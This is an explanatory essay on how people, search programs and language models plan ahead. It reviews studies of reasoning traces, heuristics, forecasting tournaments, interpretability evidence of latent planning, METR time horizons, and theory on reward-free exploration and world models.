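Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against one another. For the 14 models whose full written reasoning before answering was available, the researchers used GPT-5 to turn the text into a tree of the moves that each model had considered. A model's deepest line averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, compared with four to six for people. The comparison is loose because the researchers measured the models' depth from their text, while the human figure was inferred from people's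 moves.

Chen and colleagues also tested how the models used their deeper lines, by predicting each model's move from its tree in two ways. One rule scored only the position immediately after the model's own move. The other carried scores back from the ends of the lines, as a chess program does. The first rule predicted moves better for every model they analysed, whereas people's moves in this game fit deeper search better.

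The researchers then deleted parts of the written reasoning and had three of the models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns, depending on the model. When the researchers put back only the passages about that move and its immediate consequences, the decision changed in fewer than 5% of turns. Putting back the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

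So these models wrote longer plans than they needed for their choices. Ignoring the later moves might be sensible if a model's picture of the board becomes unreliable after several imaginary moves. The deletions also cannot rule out look-ahead that a model does without writing it down. The analysis left out proprietary models such as GPT-5 because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

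### When simple rules are accurate

Researchers disagree about whether shortcuts like these are a defect. Katsikopoulos (2024), in *Human and Artificial Decision Making*, describes three readings of Simon's bounded rationality:

- **Optimising under constraints.** In economics, the usual reading is that people still choose the best option, given what it costs them to think and search. Simon had rejected this account of satisficing.
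- **Falling short of the optimum.** Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and many other psychologists study the errors that people make when they rely on heuristics, or mental shortcuts.
- **Using rules that suit the environment.** Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study which heuristics work well in practice, and where. They argue that ignoring information can make a decision better.

The habit of abandoning a line of choices when it reaches a large loss could fit any of these. It saves effort but causes errors in the laboratory. Whether it is a good rule overall depends on how often large losses in ordinary life are followed by larger gains, which the experiment did not measure.

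Katsikopoulos and his colleagues tested the third reading on 64 classification tasks, with between 95 and 32,561 cases each. They compared two kinds of simple rule with a standard machine-learning method that builds decision trees from data. One simple rule, tallying, counts the reasons for each answer, weighting them all equally. The other, a fast-and-frugal tree, asks a few questions in order and can reach a decision after any of them. Each simple rule came within about half a percentage point of the standard method. The standard method did better on the easier tasks, and the simple rules did better on the harder ones.

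A likely reason is that a method with many adjustable parts can fit chance patterns in the data it learned from, which do not recur in new cases. A rule with few parts is less able to do this. The test shows that a simple process can produce good results, but it is not evidence that people use such rules, because no person made a decision in it.

Katsikopoulos also describes a case in which a slightly more elaborate rule might have saved lives. At NATO checkpoints in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2009, soldiers had to decide whether approaching cars were a threat. In 1,020 of 1,053 incidents involving civilians, they seem to have relied only on whether the car obeyed their instructions. These incidents killed or injured 204 people. Katsikopoulos and a colleague consulted military experts and added to this rule a few questions about other signs of a threat. They calculated that the new rule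 would have reduced casualties to 78. However, the records included only seven suicide attacks, too few to show how reliably the rule would identify attackers.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared the accuracy of experts and formulas since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book on the subject. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies, the latest from 1988. Each study compared experts' predictions with those of a mechanical procedure on the same question about the same kind of case. The procedures were mostly statistical formulas and tables that always give the same answer for the same facts.

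The mechanical procedure was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, they did about equally well. The mechanical procedure's consistency probably explains part of the difference, since people often give different answers to the same question on different days.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the machines were so simple, but they show that a procedure can match or beat an expert without deciding as the expert does. For example, a formula can predict whether a patient will relapse without imagining the patient's future, though people must still choose what to predict and which facts to use.

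### A tournament of forecasts

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested modern language models on a less routine task, predicting how much money new business projects would raise. They chose 30 American technology projects seeking funds from the public on Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have learned the results. GPT-5 wrote an anonymous summary of about 500 words for each project, leaving out how much the project had raised so far. The researchers collected all the forecasts within three days in the autumn of 2025 and published them before the results were known.

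Each model saw the projects in pairs and predicted which of the two would raise more. It judged every pair once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons, and its ranking ordered the projects by how many comparisons they won. The researchers divided the same 870 comparisons among 346 managers, who judged three pairs each, and combined the answers into one ranking. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, while on camera and without AI or a search engine.

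The main measure was the rank correlation between the forecast and the final order, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random guessing. Another measure was the money raised by a forecaster's top five picks, as a share of the money raised by the five most successful projects.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
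| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The managers ranked the projects poorly but were good at spotting the few very successful ones. This matters because the projects raised anything from $10 to $481,926. An investor choosing five of them would have done much better by following the managers than by following the best investor.

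The best model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and choosing the best of about 20 models after seeing the results also exaggerates that lead. But the average correlation across the models was 0.51, still higher than the best investor's, so the lead does not depend on one lucky model. In a second test with 26 other projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest, though correlations were somewhat lower and no people took part. The evidence about people is weaker, since three investors are too few to represent their profession.

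Teams of people and models did not improve on the best model. Combining that model's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, below the model's own 0.74. Combining two strong models gave 0.77, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers formed these teams only by merging rankings that people and models had made separately. People who could discuss a project with a model, or check facts it had missed, might do better.

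Forecasting is also only part of planning. The question supplied the goal, since more money counted as better, and nobody had to work through a series of actions. A founder planning a campaign would need to know how much it would raise with a lower price or a different video, which the tournament did not test. In the driving test described earlier, GPT-5 was right far more often about what would happen than about what would happen if the car acted differently.

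An investor who only has to choose among existing projects needs less planning. If the investment is too small to affect a project's success, the investor can plan in one step by predicting each project's result and choosing the highest. The decision then depends mostly on the forecast, and the investor supplies the goal.

### Medical diagnosis

Medical diagnosis can involve more planning than the tournament did, because a doctor has to decide what to find out next. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes a test on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which measured the accuracy of the diagnosis and the resources used to reach it. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, imitates a panel of doctors with different approaches. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85% of the cases correctly,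 while 21 American and British doctors diagnosed 19.9% correctly.

The gap probably overstates the system's advantage in ordinary practice. The doctors were all generalists, and they had to work without textbooks, search engines, specialists or colleagues. A doctor stuck on such a case would normally turn to one of these.

A study of real patients by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, also found that an AI model did better than doctors. Michigan Public's report on the study, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), gives the example of a patient with a blood clot in the lungs whose symptoms improved, then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. The AI model found signs in the patient's records of lupus, a disease that can inflame the heart, and its explanation was correct.

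Cases like these are closer to Simon's well-structured problems than to his ill-structured ones, because each has a correct diagnosis and the goal is clearly to find it. A company deciding what new product to develop has no correct answer to find, so a machine's success at diagnosis is weak evidence of how well it would make that decision.

In all these tests, someone else set the goal. Comparisons without a set task are rarer, but researchers have compared how people and machines explore Crafter, a video game about survival.

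### Do machines only extrapolate from the past?

Some scholars of business strategy doubt that results like the tournament's carry over to the most important decisions, an objection Csaszar and colleagues associate with Teppo Felin, Todd Zenger and Matthias Holweg. Felin and Zenger write, "Innovative strategies depend more on novel, well-reasoned theories than on well-crunched numbers." The objection is that a machine that has learned from past data can only extend the patterns in those data. People can also form a theory of what causes what, and use it to reason about things for which no data exist yet, such as demand for a product that nobody has made.

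The tournament is evidence against the broadest version of this claim, because every project was new to the models and they still predicted better than the people did. But a new gadget on Kickstarter usually resembles many earlier ones, and the public responds within weeks. Csaszar and colleagues accept that the setting may therefore have favoured pattern-matching, and that predicting the success of a new kind of business in a new industry could be harder for a machine.

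In the same study, models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, tended to forecast better. Scores on a test of broad academic knowledge had no clear relation to forecasting. This is some evidence that the models did more than retrieve similar cases, but it rests on 19 models, many of them from the same few families.

The objection also assumes that causal theories improve people's predictions, and the evidence for that is mixed. The investors presumably had theories about what makes a product sell, yet one of them did hardly better than chance. In many of the 136 older studies, formulas that contained no theory predicted more accurately than experts.

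Katsikopoulos offers an opposing case. The historian Allan Lichtman predicts American presidential elections with 13 true-or-false statements drawn from theories of politics, economics and psychology. If six or more are false, he predicts that the party in power will lose. In 2016, forecasts from large data sets gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning, while Lichtman correctly predicted a victory for Donald Trump. However, a candidate with a 71.4% chance loses more than a quarter of the time, so one election is weak evidence against those forecasts. Lichtman's method wrongly predicted a victory for Kamala Harris in 2024.

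Csaszar and colleagues themselves cite AI systems that have discovered physical laws and designed proteins, so the objection is too strong if it means that machines can never produce a new idea.

A better test would use ventures that look unpromising on past data but make sense under a clearly stated causal theory. People and machines would have to register their forecasts in advance, including how each venture would do if its founders changed the plan. The machines should also be allowed to propose their own theories, because in the tournament they only chose between projects people had already designed.

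## How do AI systems look ahead when they are given a goal?

AI systems that have to plan a series of actions look ahead in two main ways. Chess programs and similar systems run a search procedure that their programmers designed. Language models usually have no such procedure, so any planning they do takes place in their internal activity or in the text they write.

### Searching a tree of moves

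A chess program can arrange possible futures as a tree. The root is the present position, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply branches again. The program stops after a certain number of moves, scores the positions it has reached (the leaves), and passes the scores back towards the root. At each position, it passes back the highest score among the branches if it is the program's turn and the lowest if it is the opponent's, because it assumes the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program. Programmers call this rule minimax.

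Suppose the score is the value of the program's pieces minus the value of the opponent's, with a pawn worth 1 and a knight worth 3. The two sides are level. The program's knight can either take a pawn that another pawn defends or retreat:

| Program's move | Score at once | Opponent's reply | Score after the reply | Value passed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight takes pawn | +1 | Pawn takes knight | −2 | −2 |
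| | | King moves | +1 | |
| Knight retreats | 0 | Pawn advances | 0 | 0 |
| | | King moves | 0 | |

A chess program might have to choose between taking a pawn with its knight and retreating the knight. If it considered only its own move, it would take the pawn, which is worth 1 point. If it searches one move further, it finds that the opponent would then take the knight, which is worth 3 points, so the capture has a net value of −2. Retreating is the better move, even though it looks worse at first.

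The three-room robot has no opponent, so its search would pass back the highest value at every step. Where chance decides what happens, a search passes back an average of the values, weighted by probability. If getting through the sticky door leads to a future worth 10 and failing leads to one worth 6, trying the door is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8.

The quality of the search depends on how accurately the program scores the positions where it stops looking ahead. A two-move search that ends with the program losing its knight would miss a chance to win a queen on the next move. Deep Blue dealt with this by searching very deeply and using a scoring rule that its builders had largely written and tuned themselves. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to score positions by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated who would win and which moves were worth searching.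 AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

MuZero, a DeepMind system from 2019, also learned its world model, and it searched without using the rules of the game. It learned to predict only what the search needed, such as the likely winner and the most promising moves, without having to reproduce the board. In board games, programmers still set the goal by defining what counted as a win.

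### Does a model that writes one word at a time plan?

A network can also learn to look ahead without a search program around it. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of this inside a chess-playing network, and *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites their result as a reason to look for something similar in language models. But looking ahead helps on nearly every move in chess, and it is less obvious that it helps so often in writing.

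A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the basic form of training, it learns to predict each next token in real text. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, argue that this encourages short-sightedness, because the model is always given the correct text so far, even where its own choice would have led to a dead end, and so never has to continue from its own mistakes. They illustrate the problem with a four-by-four Sudoku, in which every row, column and two-by-two block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Going by its row and column, the first blank could be 1 or 3. A later blank can only be 3, so the first must be 1. A model that fills in the blanks in order has to work out the later one before it can be sure of the first.

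*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a testable definition of planning in language models. A model does latent planning when its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit it (backward planning).

Their example of the difference is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin internally when it reaches "Texas", and that may be why it writes "Austin" two words later. But it would probably have written "is" whatever the capital was, so the example contains no backward planning.

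The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple test of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave models from the Qwen-3 family prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and a model can choose "an" reliably only if it has already selected a word that begins with a vowel. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. All of them were good at writing "a" where it was correct, but "a" is much more common than "an", and the two smallest models wrote it every time. Only the largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

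In a similar test that involved counting, some of the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so being unable to find the later word does not fully explain why the smaller models failed.

Hanna and Ameisen then examined the models' internal activity with transcoders, auxiliary networks that separate the activity into features that should each respond to a single concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for accountants was active before the model wrote the article "an". Switching off such features made the model less likely to write "an". In cases where a model had failed, multiplying the features' activity by five made it much more likely to write "an", while boosting random features did not help. The intervention also worked on the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, so these seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

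The accountant feature favours the word "an" mostly through other features, including some that favour a particular article. When the researchers boosted it while holding all the others fixed, the effect mostly disappeared. The feature may also resemble "an" in the model's internal code and so favour it directly, but that would explain little of the effect. This is good evidence of planning, though the plan covers only two words.

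### Rhymes and longer plans

Rhyming couplets need a longer plan. A poet can choose the rhyme early and build the line towards it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A "rabbit" feature inside the model controlled both the last word and the words leading up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning when they gave the Qwen-3 models the opening lines of 985 couplets. The largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. It seemed to write most of the second line without much preparation, then use the sound at the end of the first line near the end of the second. When the researchers replaced the internal features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward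 planning. But the words they wrote before it did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so there was no clear backward planning.

The models showed a few signs of planning short phrases. In a small minority of couplets, the largest model activated a feature for a word such as "night" before it wrote "in the night". Activating such features in ordinary stories sometimes made the models write a whole phrase that suited the word, and larger models did this more often.

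Ma and Rui tested whether models use the information about an upcoming rhyme that their internal activity contains. They studied models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the rhyming word from the activity at the line break, about eight tokens before the model would write it. In the larger models, the activity at the line break carried much more information about the rhyme than the activity at the next few tokens. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each word is.

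The researchers then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the second line ended in the new rhyme 63% of the time when the replacement was made at the most effective layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did, even though the probe had found the rhyme at the line break. Those two models changed their rhyme when the researchers altered the activity at the last word of the first line, so they apparently take the rhyme from that word and not from the copy at the line break.

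The figure of 63% comes from only five pairs of couplets, with 20 attempts each, and the margin of error runs from 48% to 78%, but the difference from near zero is still large. Model size cannot fully explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as big as the Gemma model. The test measured only the rhyme at the end of the line, so it does not show whether Gemma chose the words leading up to the rhyme to prepare for it.

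How far ahead a model's activity carries information seems to depend on what the task requires. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small language models on an artificial grammar and on a path-finding puzzle. They compressed each model's internal activity into a limited set of codes, and then measured how much the code for the activity before writing began, A, had in common with the code for the activity behind a later token, B. Their measure was mutual information,

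I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if knowing A is no help in predicting B, and it rises as the two become more closely linked.

In the grammar task, where the next token depends mostly on its neighbours, mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. The puzzle gave the model a jumbled list of links between numbered points and asked for a path from point 1 to point 2. In this task, mutual information stayed high for later steps. On the shorter puzzles, the early activity was more closely linked to the second point along the route than to the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the destination.

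Each puzzle also had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no intermediate points with them. On the short puzzles, the activity of a model with ordinary training contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it did not take as about the decoy. On the longer puzzles, the ratio was 1.45. This resembles one part of tree search, which also has to represent lines of play it will not choose. But Ma and Rui's experiment is a reason for caution, because information can be present without affecting the output, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not alter the activity to see what would change.

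Training can encourage look-ahead more directly. Noci and colleagues made a model process several internal steps before writing certain tokens, and trained those steps to predict later tokens. Accuracy rose from 78% to 93.5% on four-by-four Sudokus, and from 12.5% to 35.5% on nine-by-nine ones. A comparison model given extra tokens to process, but not trained to use them to look ahead, reached 86% on the small puzzles and stayed at 12.5% on the large ones. Extra processing therefore helped with the small puzzles but could not explain the improvement on the large ones. On mazes, the gain was only three percentage points.

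All these models are far smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, and their planning generally improved with size. The experiments suggest that planning more than a few words ahead without writing the plan out is rare in open models of this size, but the results are weak evidence about the limits of the largest systems.

### Testing for a goal in behaviour and inside the model

A model could plan ahead without planning towards the goal in its instructions. Its behaviour alone does not show which goal it is pursuing, because it may pursue the instructed goal and fail for lack of ability, or achieve that goal while pursuing a different one that requires the same actions.

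In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. On seven-by-seven grids, 97% of its moves were on a shortest route. The figure fell to 79% on fifteen-by-fifteen grids, and to 67% in mazes with only one route between any two squares. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore seemed to respond to where the goal was rather than rely on a habit such as always heading right.

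The researchers also put a key in some of the grids. When the model needed the key to open a door on its way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually matter in games. If so, associations from training influenced how the model pursued the goal it was given.

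The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity before it began its written reasoning. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at finding walls. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model was still trying to reach the goal but often failed because its picture of the grid was inaccurate.

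This is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the case. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the model closer to any given square, so a mistaken move will often be right by chance on an inaccurate map. The match was highest in grids with few walls, at 88%, and fell to 37% in the mazes. The real map also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed one.

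Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the written reasoning and 66.5% after it. It predicted longer sequences better before the reasoning than after, but even then it got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Guessing each move at random would succeed about once in a thousand tries, but this is a weak baseline because a route to a goal often continues in the same direction for several squares. The reconstructed map also became less accurate after the reasoning, falling from about 75% to 60%. By then the model may have been computing mainly its next move, which no longer required the whole grid.

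Most of this evidence shows that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. Altering the activity that the probes had read, one layer at a time, did not change the model's moves. Altering all the layers at once did, but only at the tokens for the map or just before the model gave its move. The behavioural tests are therefore stronger evidence than the probes that the model was pursuing the goal.

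### From a few words to 27 hours

These short internal plans contrast with how much work language-model agents can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an agent by its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that the agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length means the time a human expert would need. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to the agent's results. In a simple form, the curve is

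P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. If b is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. By March 2026 the figure was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and harder tasks, and found that public models reached up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers.

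The agent works in a loop in which it plans a little, acts, and plans again, so it did not have to predict 27 hours of events before it started. It also did not necessarily run for 27 hours, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Suppose a program adds up invoices incorrectly and an agent has to repair it. The agent's model writes out its reasoning, proposes a change and uses a tool to run the program's tests. The surrounding software adds the test results to the text that the model reads next. If a test fails, the model has new evidence about the fault and can try another change. The model never has to foresee the whole repair because, like the animal in Simon's maze, it can look again after each move.

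Written reasoning helps because each token the model writes becomes part of its later input. In the four-by-four Sudoku, before filling in the first blank, the model can write down that the later one must be 3, so it doesn't have to work out both numbers internally before answering. On longer jobs, an agent can keep a file listing what it has tried and what remains to be done, and reread it when the earlier text no longer fits in the model's input.

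Language models do not always use the plans they write. Chen and colleagues found that when language models played four-in-a-row, the deeper parts of their written analysis made almost no difference to their moves. But in that game, the models got no outside correction while writing out an imagined line of play. A coding agent gets such correction when it runs a test, so even a poor plan can lead to a good fix.

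Correcting errors can greatly improve an agent's chance of completing a long job. If a job takes 100 steps and each goes right 99% of the time, the agent gets through all of them without an error only about 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, the chance of finishing with none left rises to about 90%. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues, who attributed the longer time horizons of newer models mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

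The exact number of hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half, but hardly changed their rate of growth. Equal multiples of human time also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

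The tasks also suit this way of working. METR designs most of them to be self-contained, with a clear test of success that a computer can apply, whereas METR (2026) notes that most human projects lasting months require collaboration. Agents do less well when success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. The models are improving, with work that was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier now "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. But an agent designing a test cannot run a program after each step to check whether the test is getting better, so it has to judge its own progress.

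## Can an agent plan before it knows its goal?

A chess program, a model writing a couplet and an agent repairing software all have a goal before they start looking ahead. An agent without a goal can still do much of what planning requires. It can learn what its actions lead to and put itself in a good position for whatever goal comes later. But it cannot choose between two plans until it has a way to rank their results.

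### Why prediction does not select a plan

Having no goal amounts to a reward of zero for everything, so all 256 of the three-room robot's four-step sequences tie. The robot could pick the first sequence on its list, but that choice would not use its predictions.

For any fixed behaviour, there is also a reward function that makes it optimal. For example, a robot might pick up the cup and put it down again forever. An observer can write down what the robot does in each state, then assign a reward of 1 to that action and 0 to every other. No behaviour can then score higher than the robot's own. The same method works for a robot that walks in circles or switches itself off. The patrol that Abel and colleagues described is not a counterexample, because two different behaviours achieve it and the difficulty was in rewarding both.

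Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* how a world model, a goal and a policy are related. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, though watching the agent in one environment is generally not enough to determine its goal. Their theorem shows that a world model can be recovered from a policy and a set of goals. A world model alone determines neither the goal nor the policy.

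### Exploring before the goal arrives

An agent can prepare before it knows its goal. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent moves around an unfamiliar environment and records what happens, without receiving any reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and has to find a nearly optimal policy using only those records.

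Wandering at random can be a very slow way to explore. Suppose a room lies at the end of a passage where the robot has to choose the right one of four actions ten times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. A robot that moves at random will get through on about one try in a million. Jin and colleagues' agent instead learns to reach each place deliberately. It works in episodes, each a fixed number of steps long:

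1. The agent picks one state and one moment, such as "in the store room, holding the cup, at step 3". It creates a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that moment and 0 for everything else.
2. It uses an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to find policies that earn this reward. The best policy is the one most likely to reach the chosen state on time.
3. It changes these policies so that, on reaching the state, they pick the next action at random. This ensures that the agent tries every action there.
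4. It repeats the process for every state and moment, and keeps all the policies.
5. It runs many more episodes, using a randomly chosen policy from the collection each time, and records every move and its result.
6. It counts what followed each action in each state. If the clockwise door out of the office worked in 190 of 200 tries, the estimated probability is 95%.
7. When a reward function arrives, the agent plans with these estimates as if they were exact.

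The exploration is therefore "reward-free" only in the sense that no task supplies a reward. The agent still gives itself a temporary goal for each state, and its designers chose to make it visit every state.

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent ignores them. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, even the best policy reaches one state only once in a million episodes. Ignoring it is safe here because the reward for each step is between 0 and 1, so a rarely reached state can add very little to the total. It would not be safe if the state were millions of times worse than any ordinary outcome.

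Jin and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − p, the agent can plan well for every possible reward function after at most

c · [ H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε ]

episodes of exploration, where ι = log(SAH/(pε)) and c is a constant that does not depend on the environment. The other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect on the first part of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| S | Number of states | Doubling S multiplies it by about 4 |
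| A | Number of actions | Doubling A multiplies it by about 2 |
| H | Steps in each episode | Doubling H multiplies it by about 32 |
| ε | How far the plan's expected reward may fall short of the best possible | Halving ε multiplies it by about 4 |
| p | Allowed chance that the guarantee fails | Very small, because p appears only inside a logarithm |

The first part of the bound covers the episodes the agent records in step 5. It contains ε² because halving the error of an estimate from random samples takes four times as many samples. The second part covers the practice the agent needs to learn how to reach each state. The first part is larger only when ε is very small.

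Learning for a single reward function known in advance takes about SAH²/ε² episodes, one factor of S fewer than preparing for every possible reward function. An agent that knows the reward function only needs to estimate how good the results of each action are on average, while an agent that might receive any reward function needs to know the probability of every possible next state, because the goal could depend on any of them. Jin and colleagues proved that no method can avoid the extra factor of S in the worst case. Leaving H aside, preparing for every goal therefore takes about S times as many episodes as preparing for one. By this rough measure, the three-room robot, which has twelve states, should explore in advance only if it expects more than about a dozen unrelated goals.

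These worst-case figures can be far too high. For the three-room robot, with four-step episodes and ε = 0.1, the first part of the bound comes to about 59 million episodes, even without the constant and the logarithm. Yet about 500 tries would be enough to estimate, to within two percentage points, how often a door sticks. The bound is so high because it must also hold for environments with no regularities to exploit, whereas the robot's doors work the same way wherever the cup is.

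Most real environments have too many states to visit one by one, so an agent has to generalise from a description of each state and action. In *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) studied descriptions made up of d numbers, called features. If weighted sums of the features give both the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next, about d³H⁶/ε² episodes are enough, regardless of the number of states. Their agent explores by rewarding itself for trying the actions whose results are most uncertain.

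But the features may only be good enough to calculate how much reward the agent can still earn from each position. Wang and colleagues proved that any method of reward-free exploration may then need an exponentially growing number of episodes, even in an environment without chance. If the agent knows the reward from the start, the same features are enough to learn efficiently in such an environment. So features that help an agent judge its progress towards a known goal may be of little use in preparing for an unknown one. To prepare, the agent needs features that describe how the world changes.

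### What an agent needs to be good at many goals

Jin and colleagues' agent builds a world model first and receives goals later. Richens and colleagues asked whether an agent that is good at achieving many goals must have learned a world model, however its designers built it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that an agent doesn't need one, because it can react directly to the world and use the world as "its own best model".

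In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem stating that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows much less. Under strong assumptions, it shows that a good regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. This pattern of responses counts as a model under the theorem, so a machine that took the same action in every state would qualify.

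Their own theorem has four main assumptions:

- **The environment is simple.** It has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and the probabilities never change. Every state is reachable from every other.
- **Goals can have many stages.** A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen eventually and then being in the store room one step later. It can also offer a choice between sequences.
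- **The agent is competent.** On every such goal, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.
- **The agent does not act at random.** Given the same goal and the same history, it always does the same thing.

Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can then estimate the probability P of any result of any action just by giving the agent goals and seeing what it does. The error is at most

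√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For example, suppose the robot's door works 95% of the time, its goals can have up to 101 subgoals, and it succeeds 90% as often as the best possible agent. The observer's estimate will be within about 3.2 percentage points of the truth. If the robot succeeded only half as often as the best possible agent, the error would be at most 4.4 points. If it succeeded 90% as often but its goals could have up to 1,001 subgoals, the error would be at most about one point. Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore have learned a lot about its environment if it can handle very long goals.

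In the proof, the observer offers the agent bets. For example, the observer tells the robot to try the clockwise door out of the office 100 times, returning to the office after each attempt, and to bet on the result. The high bet wins if the door works more than r times, and the low bet wins otherwise. The robot's first action commits it to one bet. The high bet wins 62% of the time if r is 94, but only 44% of the time if r is 95. A perfect robot will therefore switch from the high bet to the low bet when r reaches 95, so the observer can infer that the door works about 95% of the time. An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late, so the error in the observer's estimate depends on δ.

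An agent that only has to bring about the next state does not need a world model. To reach the kitchen in one move, the robot has to know that the clockwise door is the best choice, but not whether it works 95% or 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices may give no information about the probabilities.

They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The guarantee did not apply to these agents because they failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average when the agents did well on average.

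The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. The rhyming experiments similarly found that a model's activity can contain information the model doesn't use. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes irreversible events such as smashing the cup.

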